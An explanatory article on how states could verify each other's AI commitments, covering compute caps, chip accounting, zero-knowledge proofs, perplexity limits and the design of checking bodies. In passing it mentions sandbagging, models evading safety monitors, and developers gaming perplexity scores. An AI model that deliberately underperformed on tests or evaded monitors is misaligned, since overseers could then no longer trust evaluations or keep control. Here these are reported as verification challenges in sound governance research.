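# How states can let international bodies check their AI programmes without giving up sovereignty

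## Why states want proof about each other's AI and resist giving it

Governments have begun to discuss promises to one another about artificial intelligence (AI). These might cap the size of the models that anyone may train, forbid the use of AI to develop biological weapons, or require a human to take part in certain military decisions. A rival gains little from such a promise if it cannot tell whether the other side is keeping it. Inspectors could check laboratories and computing centres, but they could also learn commercial and military secrets, so governments have good reason to refuse them entry. Researchers call the search for checks acceptable to both sides AI verification. The work borrows heavily from arms control and cryptography, and so far it consists mostly of designs and prototypes.

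### What an AI programme contains

A state's AI programme consists of the companies, laboratories, government agencies and machines under its jurisdiction that build and run AI systems. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, divides the inputs to AI into data (the text and other material from which a model learns), algorithms (the code that turns the data into a model) and compute (the processing power used to build or run AI, counted in chips or arithmetic operations). Engineers first train a model, which sets the numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. They then fine-tune it to adjust its behaviour, and finally run it to do work, which is called inference.

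Each stage produces technical data: lists of chips and their owners, logs of which machines ran and for how long, code, weights, test results, and reports of incidents in which a system did something its makers had not intended. These items vary greatly in sensitivity. A rival can learn something about a state's capacity from a chip count, but a copy of the weights gives it the model itself.

Civilian and military AI work overlap at nearly every point. Companies working for civilian purposes have advanced the frontier, as Harack and colleagues note, and armed forces and intelligence agencies can adapt what those companies make. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster of advanced chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Unlike a missile silo, whose shape reveals its single use, a rack of AI chips looks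 the same whether it is training a chatbot or analysing reconnaissance photographs, so a check on the first activity can easily extend to the second.

### Why a rival's word is not enough

Harack and colleagues describe two routes from unchecked competition to war. In one, an arms race grows so expensive and frightening that a state prefers fighting now to arming indefinitely. In the other, a state expects its rival to gain a decisive lead and attacks before that happens. Credible information could weaken both motives. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives the example of a state showing that its civilian computers are doing civilian work, or that it is not building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. There is also a commercial motive for wanting proof, since a company that pays for safety measures loses ground to a competitor that only pretends to.

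Much of this has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Two players are both better off if both show restraint than if neither does, but each does best by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. When the same players meet repeatedly, restraint can last, provided that each can detect a violation and respond to it.

Violations of rules on AI are hard to detect from outside. Satellite images show roughly how big a data centre is, and perhaps its power supply, but not which computations run inside. Spies and cyber operations sometimes reveal more, though not dependably, and a government may hesitate to publish what it learned for fear of exposing its source. Harack and colleagues conclude that these national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools, used from outside) cannot by themselves establish whether another state is obeying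 rules about AI development. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but it is much harder to prove that no hidden team is working on a forbidden one. That takes a great deal of evidence of different kinds, and some doubt will remain.

### Verification, confidence-building and consent

Verification means checking whether a state is keeping an agreed rule, using evidence beyond the state's own word. The state being checked is the inspected state, and the international organisation or joint commission that checks it is the checking body. Technical papers call them the "prover" and the "verifier". The process usually starts with a declaration, a formal statement of what the state has or does, which others then test.

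A confidence-building measure is a notification, visit or data exchange that reduces fear and misreading between states without limiting what they may own. Suppose one government tells another that a very large training run will begin next month. If no rule covers such runs, the message is a confidence-building measure. It may prevent a nasty surprise, but it may also be false. If a treaty caps the size of training runs and a joint commission can compare the message with chip records, the same message becomes a declaration within a verification system. Harack and colleagues draw a similar distinction, saying that confidence-building measures help where states have agreed no regime, or alongside one, but are not designed to be verifiable. The Biological Weapons Convention has such measures and still lacks a verification protocol. Verification also builds confidence, because a state that passes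 a check reassures its neighbours.

Both kinds of arrangement affect sovereignty, a state's right to run its own affairs, which includes deciding what outsiders may see and refusing obligations it has not accepted. Governments have explicitly defended this right in the debate on AI. At the United Nations Security Council in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, by the Xinhua reporters 尚 and 谭 (2026), records that Russia's deputy representative told the same meeting that each state should decide on controls at national level.

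Neither statement, read literally, rules out a check that a state accepts for itself. Treaties bind the states that join them, and inspectors normally enter a country with its government's consent, which is itself an exercise of sovereignty. A government that could never bind itself would have less freedom of action, since no rival would have a reason to offer restraint in exchange for its promises. Accepting inspection still limits a state, because it cannot later turn the inspectors away without breaking its word and alarming the other parties.

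Outsiders have occasionally imposed inspections, as they did on Germany after the First World War and on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, but both countries had just lost a war. Nobody can do that to the leading AI powers. The Security Council can place duties on a state, but the United States and China each hold a veto there, so each will accept only checks it considers worthwhile.

### The tradeoff between openness and security

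In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why a state that intends to keep its promise might refuse to prove it, and much of the later work on AI builds on their answer. Arming is expensive, and rivals could often save money by agreeing to arm less. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating only partly explains why rivals fail to agree, because a state can remove that fear by letting the other side inspect it, so something must make inspection dangerous.

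In their account, a deal must be transparent enough that cheating would probably come to light, but secure enough that what the monitoring state learns does not give it too large a military advantage over the inspected state. For example, inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. Where this transparency-security tradeoff is severe, no level of openness satisfies both requirements.

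Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state gains 10 if it cheats unnoticed and loses 40 if the other side finds out. With a chance of detection *p*, cheating is worth on average 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 10 − 50*p*, which reaches zero at *p* = 0.2. Cheating is therefore no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection passes 20 percent. Satellites and spies might provide 5 percent, and the rest must come from access that the inspected state grants. Suppose also that the deal is worth 6 to that state, compared with having no deal. If access at the 20 percent level exposes secrets worth 4, the state is still 2 ahead and the deal holds. If the secrets are worth 9, the state refuses, even though it never meant to cheat. If successful cheating were worth 40 instead of 10, the chance of detection would have to pass 50 percent, which would require deeper access.

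Coe and Vaynman's own model contains no such figures. It describes a repeated bargain in which one state may arm in secret and the other may respond with war or with arms of its own. The first state chooses in each round whether to open itself to monitoring, so consent is built into the model. It will refrain from secret arming if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side of the inequality is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth W to the state, compared with the V it would get if the deal collapsed. On the left-hand side, S is the surplus the deal creates compared with its collapse, which is the most the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. A cheater loses that reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons become visible, or if it fails and the monitors detect it, which they do with probability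 τ. The factor δ discounts the future. The inequality gives the lowest τ that deters cheating.

The ceiling exists because the more the monitoring state learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race. At some level of openness, it would gain more by breaking the deal and using what it knows than by keeping it. The inspected state foresees this and refuses inspection. The invented numbers reduce this risk to a single cost. A deal that depends on inspection is possible only when the floor lies below the ceiling. In this model, mistrust alone does not prevent agreement, because if openness carried no military risk, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

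Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. The disputes centred on Saddam Hussein's palaces and on the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. This happened while the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the invasion followed in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which nobody could build unnoticed. They reached no agreement on armies or air forces, where checking compliance would have required inspections. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how depleted its stocks of war material were. The United States and the Soviet Union later accepted inspections in their 1987 missile treaty,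 after narrowing them until both thought they posed little risk.

These cases show that policymakers saw the tradeoff and acted on it. It is harder to say how often it decided the outcome, since Coe and Vaynman chose a few well-documented rivalries. However, the arms races in those rivalries account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Other scholars, including Nancy Gallagher, put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that the domestic quarrels are so bitter because of the tradeoff, which leads each state to refuse the access that would satisfy the other state's hawks.

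By their criteria, AI looks like a hard case. The tradeoff is worst when the controlled item resembles ordinary civilian equipment, so that monitors must look closely, and when other secrets sit beside it. Both conditions hold for a shared computing cluster. To check whether a training run stayed under a cap, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and usage records. Daley observes that such records could also reveal how fast a state can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. Learning something secret from data handed over for another purpose is called collateral inference. AI makes it easier, because a rival can store reports that look harmless now and analyse them later with better models. Daley therefore doubts that better monitoring technology simply makes agreement easier, because the same advance that helps to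 catch a cheat also makes an honest state more nervous about what it gives away.

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that an inspector walking through a data centre would notice little beyond the layout and hardware they came to see. For everything a visit cannot settle, they would use programs designed to report one answer and retain nothing else. But they expect detailed checks on AI-enabled weapons and other mobile military devices to remain politically very hard.

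### Three tools for checking hidden data

A commitment is a short code computed from a record. The code hides the record, but when the owner later reveals the record, the checking body can compute the code again and compare it with the original code to see whether anyone has changed it. A match does not show that the record was true in the first place.

Confidential computing is a set of chip features that run a program on data while hiding both from the machine's operator. Two rival states could inspect and approve a test program together. One would then supply a secret model and the other secret test questions, and both would see only the result.

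A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to prove that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In principle, a state could use one to show that the total in a sealed computing log is below a cap without disclosing any of the entries.

If these tools worked perfectly, the tradeoff would largely disappear for rules about computation, because a state could raise the chance of detection without exposing anything more. It is much less certain that they would withstand a determined government. Companies designed confidential computing for commercial customers, and Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to bet on current versions if the United States or China tried hard to break them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that expert estimates for developing chip-based checks strong enough for use between states range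 from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Daley adds that a zero-knowledge proof can limit what an exchange reveals, under stated assumptions, but that no engineering can settle how much of the remaining risk a government should accept.

### The position in December 2026

As of December 2026 no international body has the power to inspect a state's AI programme. The United States and China have a narrow deal on handling AI incidents, and Washington says their presidents agree on keeping humans involved in military decisions made with AI, though neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026), and in July China Daily reported a new international organisation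 for AI (*Agreement on global AI organization signed*, 2026). In September Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, urged the Security Council to support systems through which states could assess and verify frontier AI (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Shih, Song and colleagues' *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November 2026, examines how the United States and China might check each other's commitments. It describes mechanisms of varying maturity and calls for further research and testing before the two countries can settle on practical arrangements.

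## Choosing which claims to check and what data they need

### From a promise to a testable claim

Negotiators first have to turn each promise into a claim that evidence could show to be false. Inspectors can't check a promise to "develop AI responsibly", because two governments could look at the same laboratory and honestly disagree about whether its owners had kept it. Suppose both governments fear that someone will build a model too powerful to control. They can't measure that directly, so they choose a quantity that tends to rise with a model's power, such as the number of arithmetic operations used in training. They then agree that nobody under their jurisdiction will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

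That is still not precise enough. Developers train modern models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text, and in reinforcement learning it practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers. If the limit covers only pretraining, a developer can move effort into the later stage. The negotiators must also decide whether an abandoned run counts, and whether a second group of chips is part of a run if it was only used to generate practice problems for the model. If the definition leaves any of this unclear, a dishonest state will use the ambiguity to evade the limit, and an honest one may exceed it by accident.

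Westover and Sheffield (2026) address a similar problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, which tries to define the uses of compute that a slowdown among AI companies should restrict. They want a definition that would slow progress even if companies relabelled their work to escape it, and that reasonable experts would apply in much the same way. Counting everything an AI company does would meet these criteria, but it would also restrict safety research and outside access to models. They therefore make exceptions, and in doubtful cases they prefer to count too much rather than too little. Between rival states, a broader definition has a further drawback, because it brings more of a defence ministry's work within reach of the inspectors.

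A well-drafted rule may still fail to address the fear that prompted it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that a checking body might establish beyond doubt that a run used fewer than a set number of operations, or that a model scored below a set mark on a risk test. Somebody would still have to work out whether staying under either limit makes anyone safer.

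### A state with 40,000 chips

Take an invented state that owns 40,000 AI chips. Each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and in practice these reach 40 percent of that speed. The state has accepted the limit of 10²⁶ operations on any one training run. It declares that its largest run used 30,000 chips for 90 days, while the other 10,000 served its defence ministry. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the declared run comes to

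30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations

which is under the limit. Had the ministry's chips joined in, the total would have been about 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is over it. The state must show that they did not join, without showing what they did instead.

The same arithmetic indicates how exact the evidence must be. About 2,150 more chips, running for the full 90 days, would have brought the run to the limit. If the declared figures for the run are right, the checking body therefore needs to know only that about 7,850 of the ministry's 10,000 chips took no part. But those figures leave little room for error. If the 30,000 chips really ran at 43 percent instead of 40, or for 97 days instead of 90, the run exceeded the limit even if none of the ministry's chips took part.

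Baker and colleagues divide checks on a state into those covering declared uses of compute and those covering undeclared uses. For declared uses, the checking body must establish that the state produced its models and their outputs in the way it describes, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, it must establish that the state has accounted for all the computing at its known data centres, and that nobody has hidden another data centre or assembled a large, scattered collection of chips.

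In the example, the 30,000-chip run is a declared use, and a secret 1,000 chips beyond the known 40,000 would be a hidden one. The ministry's chips are harder to classify, because everybody knows they exist and the state has said whom they serve, but it will not describe their work. The state still has to account for them, since a rival that left 10,000 chips unexamined would have to trust that the state was keeping to the limit.

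Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, which covers this ministry but excludes smaller users. They propose six largely independent layers of checks, from features built into chips to interviews with staff, but caution that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies.

### What each kind of claim exposes

Checking the number and location of chips is the least intrusive option. The state hands over purchase records, serial numbers and site addresses, and inspectors count the chips. Harack and colleagues observe that chips are physical objects, so states can control them more easily than data or algorithms, and that ordinary processors are a poor substitute. A rival learns the state's total capacity from the inventory, and which buildings it might want to attack in a war. The inventory cannot establish whether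 the state is complying with the limit, since 40,000 chips running for a year at the same rate could do about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times what is allowed.

To check the size of a training run, the checking body also needs logs showing which chips were used, for how long and how heavily. These logs reveal how efficient a developer's engineering is, as well as the information about bottlenecks and mobilisation that worries Daley. In return, the checking body learns the size of the run, which is somewhat related to what the resulting model can do.

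A rule could require each model to pass certain tests before release, rather than rely on arithmetic. The tests could check, for instance, whether the model would make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, which is much closer to what governments fear. Testers would need access to the finished model, under supervision or inside a protected system, and the results are sensitive. From a bad score, a rival would learn that the state has a model that can help make a weapon. The questions must also be kept secret, because a developer who has seen them can train a model to pass. Even then, testers find only what they think to look for. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test, among the open-ended problems of evaluating models.

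A passed test also means little unless the model in use is the one that was tested. To show that the two match, a state needs a way to identify a model, such as a commitment computed from its weights, and records of what each machine has loaded. The weights can stay secret, but the records reveal where the state uses a model and on what scale. Identifying a model doesn't show whether it is dangerous, so a claim about identity is useful mainly because it shows that the test results apply to the model in use.

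Some promises concern only how AI is used, such as a pledge not to develop biological weapons with it or a pledge to keep a human involved in military decisions. The same model can help a hospital design a vaccine and a weapons laboratory design a pathogen, so inspectors cannot check these promises by identifying the model or measuring its size. They would need evidence of the instructions people gave the model, what it produced and what those people did next, but a defence ministry wants to keep those records secret.

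Evidence tends to reveal more about a state's AI programme as it gets closer to what other states actually fear, so negotiators will probably have to combine indirect claims that are easy to check with a few that require intrusive checks. The checking body could use much of the same machinery for several claims. Baker and colleagues argue that, whatever the rule, most of the work is identifying which models, data and code a state used, after which the checking body can run the tests it wants.

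### Telling the forbidden from the permitted

States have long limited technologies that also have peaceful uses, including reactors, rockets, aircraft and ships. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) therefore doubt that civilian usefulness alone prevents arms control. They think it matters because it affects the information available to states, and they ask two questions about any technology that states might want to restrict.

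If outsiders can tell the forbidden thing from the permitted one, satellites or a short visit may be enough to check a claim. If they cannot, inspectors must look closely. How much a close inspection exposes depends on how deeply the technology is integrated into ordinary industry and the armed forces. Inspecting a rare, specialised item exposes little besides the item. When the technology is used throughout an economy, the same inspection exposes a great deal that has nothing to do with the agreement, and Coe and Vaynman's tradeoff becomes severe.

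AI in general does badly on both questions, but how badly depends on the claim. An inspector can distinguish a high-end AI chip from an ordinary processor far more easily than one computation on that chip from another. A rule about chips therefore covers something much easier to recognise than a rule about purposes does.

A state can also separate military computing from other work to some extent. In the example, the ministry's 10,000 chips might share halls, power and network equipment with the other 30,000, so any inspection of the training run would pass close to military work. If the state moved the ministry's chips to a separate building, inspectors could study the 30,000 in detail and would need to know only a few things about the rest. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Separation costs money, reduces flexibility, and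 makes the military building easier for an enemy to find.

### Which agreements states could verify

Limits on training are only one kind of agreement about AI. Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements into five families and estimate how far states could verify each of them now and after five years of serious effort.

| Family of agreement | Example | If states began today | After five years of serious effort |
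|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Joint work toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
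| Regulate | Rules on computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The risk of misuse sets the political limits on transfers. A state that gives chips to another can confirm that they arrived, but it has to judge for itself whether the recipient will use them against it. Pooling is easier because members of a joint institution can normally see what happens to the shared resources. Harack and colleagues mention the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled industries central to its members' security and prosperity.

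The 40,000-chip state's claim belongs in the row on data-centre computations, where the rating goes from "no" to "yes". By this assessment, the state could not prove its claim to a sceptical rival today, even if it were true. The improvement depends on new verification hardware, which has to be built and installed in data centres, and on a shared site where states can run checks on secret data.

These ratings are expert judgements that no government has tested, but they rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve fast. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for their most secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. If training can be spread across distant data centres,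 the state in the example could not show that the ministry's chips stayed out of the run by putting them in another city.

### How a limit on compute goes stale

A limit on computing operations is an indirect way to limit dangerous abilities. It is useful only while those abilities and large amounts of compute go together, and that link weakens as methods improve. The research organisation Epoch AI describes this as rising software efficiency, meaning that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute.

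Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. Three years after signing, a treaty limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁶ at the start. To keep the limit equally strict, the parties would have to lower it to about 1.25 × 10²⁵. The halving rate is hypothetical, but figures Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 suggest that the problem already exists. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ on its own would miss some strong models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

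The disclosure covers most of the models, but not all. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, another user noted that Anthropic's strongest systems could therefore have used more compute. backslashN worries about some proposed international agreements, which would monitor every large computing cluster but let research on algorithms circulate freely, assuming that nobody could do much with the algorithms without a large cluster. If a frontier model needs less compute than the planners expected, clusters too small to be monitored become dangerous sooner.

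Lowering the limit makes it somewhat more effective again, but it also changes what the inspected state must reveal. Under the limit of 10²⁶ operations, the ministry could not break the rule in 90 days with its own 10,000 chips, which can do only about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. The state only had to show that those chips did not contribute to the larger run. Under a limit of 10²⁵, about 3,200 chips are enough for a violation in 90 days, and the ministry could carry out three forbidden runs at once without any connection to the other 30,000 chips. The state would then have to prove that none of the ministry's own computing was a large training run, which requires much deeper access to the most secret part of its programme. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, progress in algorithms raises the openness needed to catch cheating but not the openness that a state can safely allow.

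### Perplexity as an alternative yardstick

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a yardstick that takes account of some of these improvements in method. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage in small pieces called tokens, usually words or parts of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

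log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. If that probability is always one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers also call the logarithm of perplexity "pretraining loss", because they measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

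Pachocki published OpenAI figures that show how quickly a fixed threshold might lose its meaning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, examines the scores of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, publicly called for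 such limits on 30 November.

All of this concerns companies, but a treaty that used perplexity would face the same difficulties. An advantage of perplexity is that it reflects better pretraining methods as well as more chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator who prefers it to compute for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. However, even a single number reveals something. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing it gives OpenAI's competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but decided that shared safety measures justified this.

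Scores per token can't be compared directly between developers whose models divide text differently. If a passage's total unpredictability is 1,000 units for two equally good models, the one that divides it into 1,000 tokens scores 1.0 per token, while the one that divides it into 1,250 scores 0.8 and looks better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, writes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted comparison would put them nearer to any fixed limit. This looks fixable, since OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for it is not hard, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily assemble a common set of test texts.

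Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised more serious objections on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives supporting figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss of about 0.876 but scores only 137. A limit set between those two loss values would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

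Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make the number look worse without weakening the model. He thinks a limit on pretraining alone would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

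In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights are public. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose at 52 percent of the speed of the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading companies' private models behave the same way, which Ivanov does not assume, a perplexity limit that everyone obeyed would at best cut the pace of progress roughly in half. Like a compute limit, it would gradually permit models that its drafters had meant to exclude.

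Gaming matters most for states. A developer could leave a model bad at predicting some trivial feature of the test text, which would worsen its perplexity score but hardly affect its usefulness. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice crude attempts, but to catch subtler ones the auditors would have to read the training algorithms and datasets, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. A state could therefore report its perplexity as a single number, without sharing weights or prompts, but a rival would have little reason to believe it unless the state also opened its code to the checking body.

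Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would confirm the figures for models the public cannot use. This would track the danger better but expose far more information. An American company can admit an auditor who answers to American courts, but a government would be admitting people who might report to its rival. Larsen and colleagues think even a simple perplexity limit would be worthwhile if a reasonable third party judged compliance, and they note that Pachocki's proposal does not specify one.

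## Choosing the checking body and limiting its power

An inspector must read the 40,000-chip state's records and decide whether its largest training run stayed under the limit. The state wants an inspector who will keep its secrets, while its rival wants one who will report anything suspicious. The rival would most trust one of its own officials, whom the state has most reason to fear. Governments have tried several ways to deal with this conflict, and their choice largely determines who sees the data and who can block the release of a finding.

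### Four kinds of checking body

Rival states can inspect each other, set up a joint commission with its own staff, give the work to a standing international agency, or leave it to national regulators that an international body audits.

| Checking body | Who sees the records | Who can block a finding | What small states gain | Cost in sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rivals themselves | Each other's officials | Nobody, though outsiders may not believe it | Whatever the rivals choose to tell them | Deep exposure to one adversary, on equal terms |
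| Joint commission | Its technical staff | Any member, if it works by consensus | A voice, if they are members | Shared control of a body with a narrow task |
| Standing agency | International inspectors | A majority of its governing board | A vote, and findings they could not produce alone | A lasting duty to admit outsiders |
| Audited national regulators | The state's own officials | In practice, the inspected state | A share in the auditing | The smallest of the four |

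The United States and the Soviet Union each sent their own officers to inspect the other under their missile treaties. Each drew its own conclusions, so neither could suppress the other's findings. But a government that relies on its own inspectors to accuse an adversary won't convince many neutral countries. And if the two agreed to overlook a violation that mainly endangered a third country, that country might never hear of it.

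A joint commission lets rival states check each other through shared staff. Daley sketches one for the United States and China. Its jointly governed technical secretariat would receive narrowly specified records of chip use and compare them with chip inventories. If the two did not match, it would ask for managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits. Argentina and Brazil have run a joint nuclear inspectorate since 1991, which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and vice versa.

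A two-state commission that works by consensus can deadlock, because the accused state can veto the finding against it. A larger commission can avoid this by voting. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal created an eight-member commission that could settle disputes over access with five votes, so Iran, China and Russia together could not have blocked a decision. The United States and China would probably refuse a rule that let other countries outvote them. Their commission would therefore work better if its staff could report the facts to both governments without the members' approval.

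The usual model for a standing agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors answer to a director general, and a board of 35 governments votes on whether a state has broken its obligations. Such an agency takes a long time to build. In a 2005 paper, later reprinted in the United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects*, Canada's government concluded from a decade of UN inspections that new UN capacities are very hard to create quickly and that states should be cautious about abandoning those they have. Canada praised the existing UN inspectorate's record and wanted experts to consider a standing UN verification body. The Security Council closed the inspectorate in 2007.

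If national regulators do the checking and are themselves audited, raw data can stay in the country. Harack and colleagues call this indirect verification and describe two versions. An international organisation can judge how completely a state has written the agreed standards into its own law, as happens in civil aviation, shipping and finance. Or states can send groups of experts to assess one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do for rules against money laundering. Harack and colleagues expect inspected states to prefer indirect checks, which let them protect their most valued secrets, and checking states to prefer direct ones, which give more reliable information.

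When the government itself might be cheating, a national regulator can't be relied on to report a secret training run ordered by the leaders it answers to. This is clearest in China, where regulators work under the Communist Party, but an American agency would face similar pressure under a president determined to win an AI race. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which developers would notify either their host government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the compute would confirm that they had done so before granting access. If developers notify only the host government, a rival country learns only what that government decides to pass on.

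### Equal rights and non-interference

Governments agreed on some ground rules for this choice in 1988. That year the UN Disarmament Commission drew up sixteen principles of verification, and the General Assembly endorsed them in December, according to the United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (1995). The principles are not binding, and under principle 12 states can judge whether a method is adequate only in the context of a particular agreement.

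Principle 13 allows all four kinds of body. The parties may do the checking themselves, or an organisation may do it at their request and with their explicit consent. In both cases the principle treats verification as an exercise of sovereignty. Principle 10 gives every state an equal right to take part in verifying the agreements it has joined. Principle 15 rules out discrimination, undue interference in a state's internal affairs, and harm to its economic, technological or social development.

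Equal rights are awkward for AI because a few countries hold most of the advanced chips. If an AI treaty had a hundred members and each could read the raw records, every member government could see the training logs of American and Chinese laboratories. The principle's wording also permits a narrower arrangement, in which every member may nominate inspectors, request an inspection and receive the finding, while the records stay with the checking body's staff. Small states would then have to trust the staff, but they would officially be as well informed as large states.

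Principle 16 requires a verification regime to cover every relevant facility and activity, so non-interference doesn't entitle a state to close its defence ministry to all questions. In the example, the ministry's 10,000 chips are plainly relevant. But principle 14 limits requests for information to those needed to determine compliance. Under the two principles, the checking body could ask whether at least 7,850 of those chips stayed out of the declared run, but would have no right to ask what they were doing instead.

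The 1995 study, which experts from sixteen countries approved unanimously, also widened the definition of verification to cover any commitment that a state makes and wants checked, even outside a treaty. A government could therefore pledge on its own to keep its training runs under a limit, and invite a neutral team to confirm that it has done so. The group included experts from China and Russia but none from the United States.

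### Whether multilateral bodies check less strictly

A government choosing between a bilateral commission and a global agency will want to know which has produced stricter checks. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues tried to measure how strict the checks were in 31 arms control agreements in a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament in Uppsala. Working at a two-day research event in April 2026, they scored each agreement from 0 to 100 based on how many checking mechanisms it has, how deep inspectors' access goes, whether inspections start automatically, how many phases of a weapon's life they cover, how independent the inspectors are, and what the agreement provides about national technical means.

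| Agreement | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I (long-range nuclear weapons) | Bilateral | 58.69 |
| New START (its successor) | Bilateral | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (the 1987 missile treaty) | Bilateral | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Multilateral | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | Multilateral | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Multilateral | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Multilateral | 17.35 |
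| Seabed Treaty | Multilateral | 13.82 |

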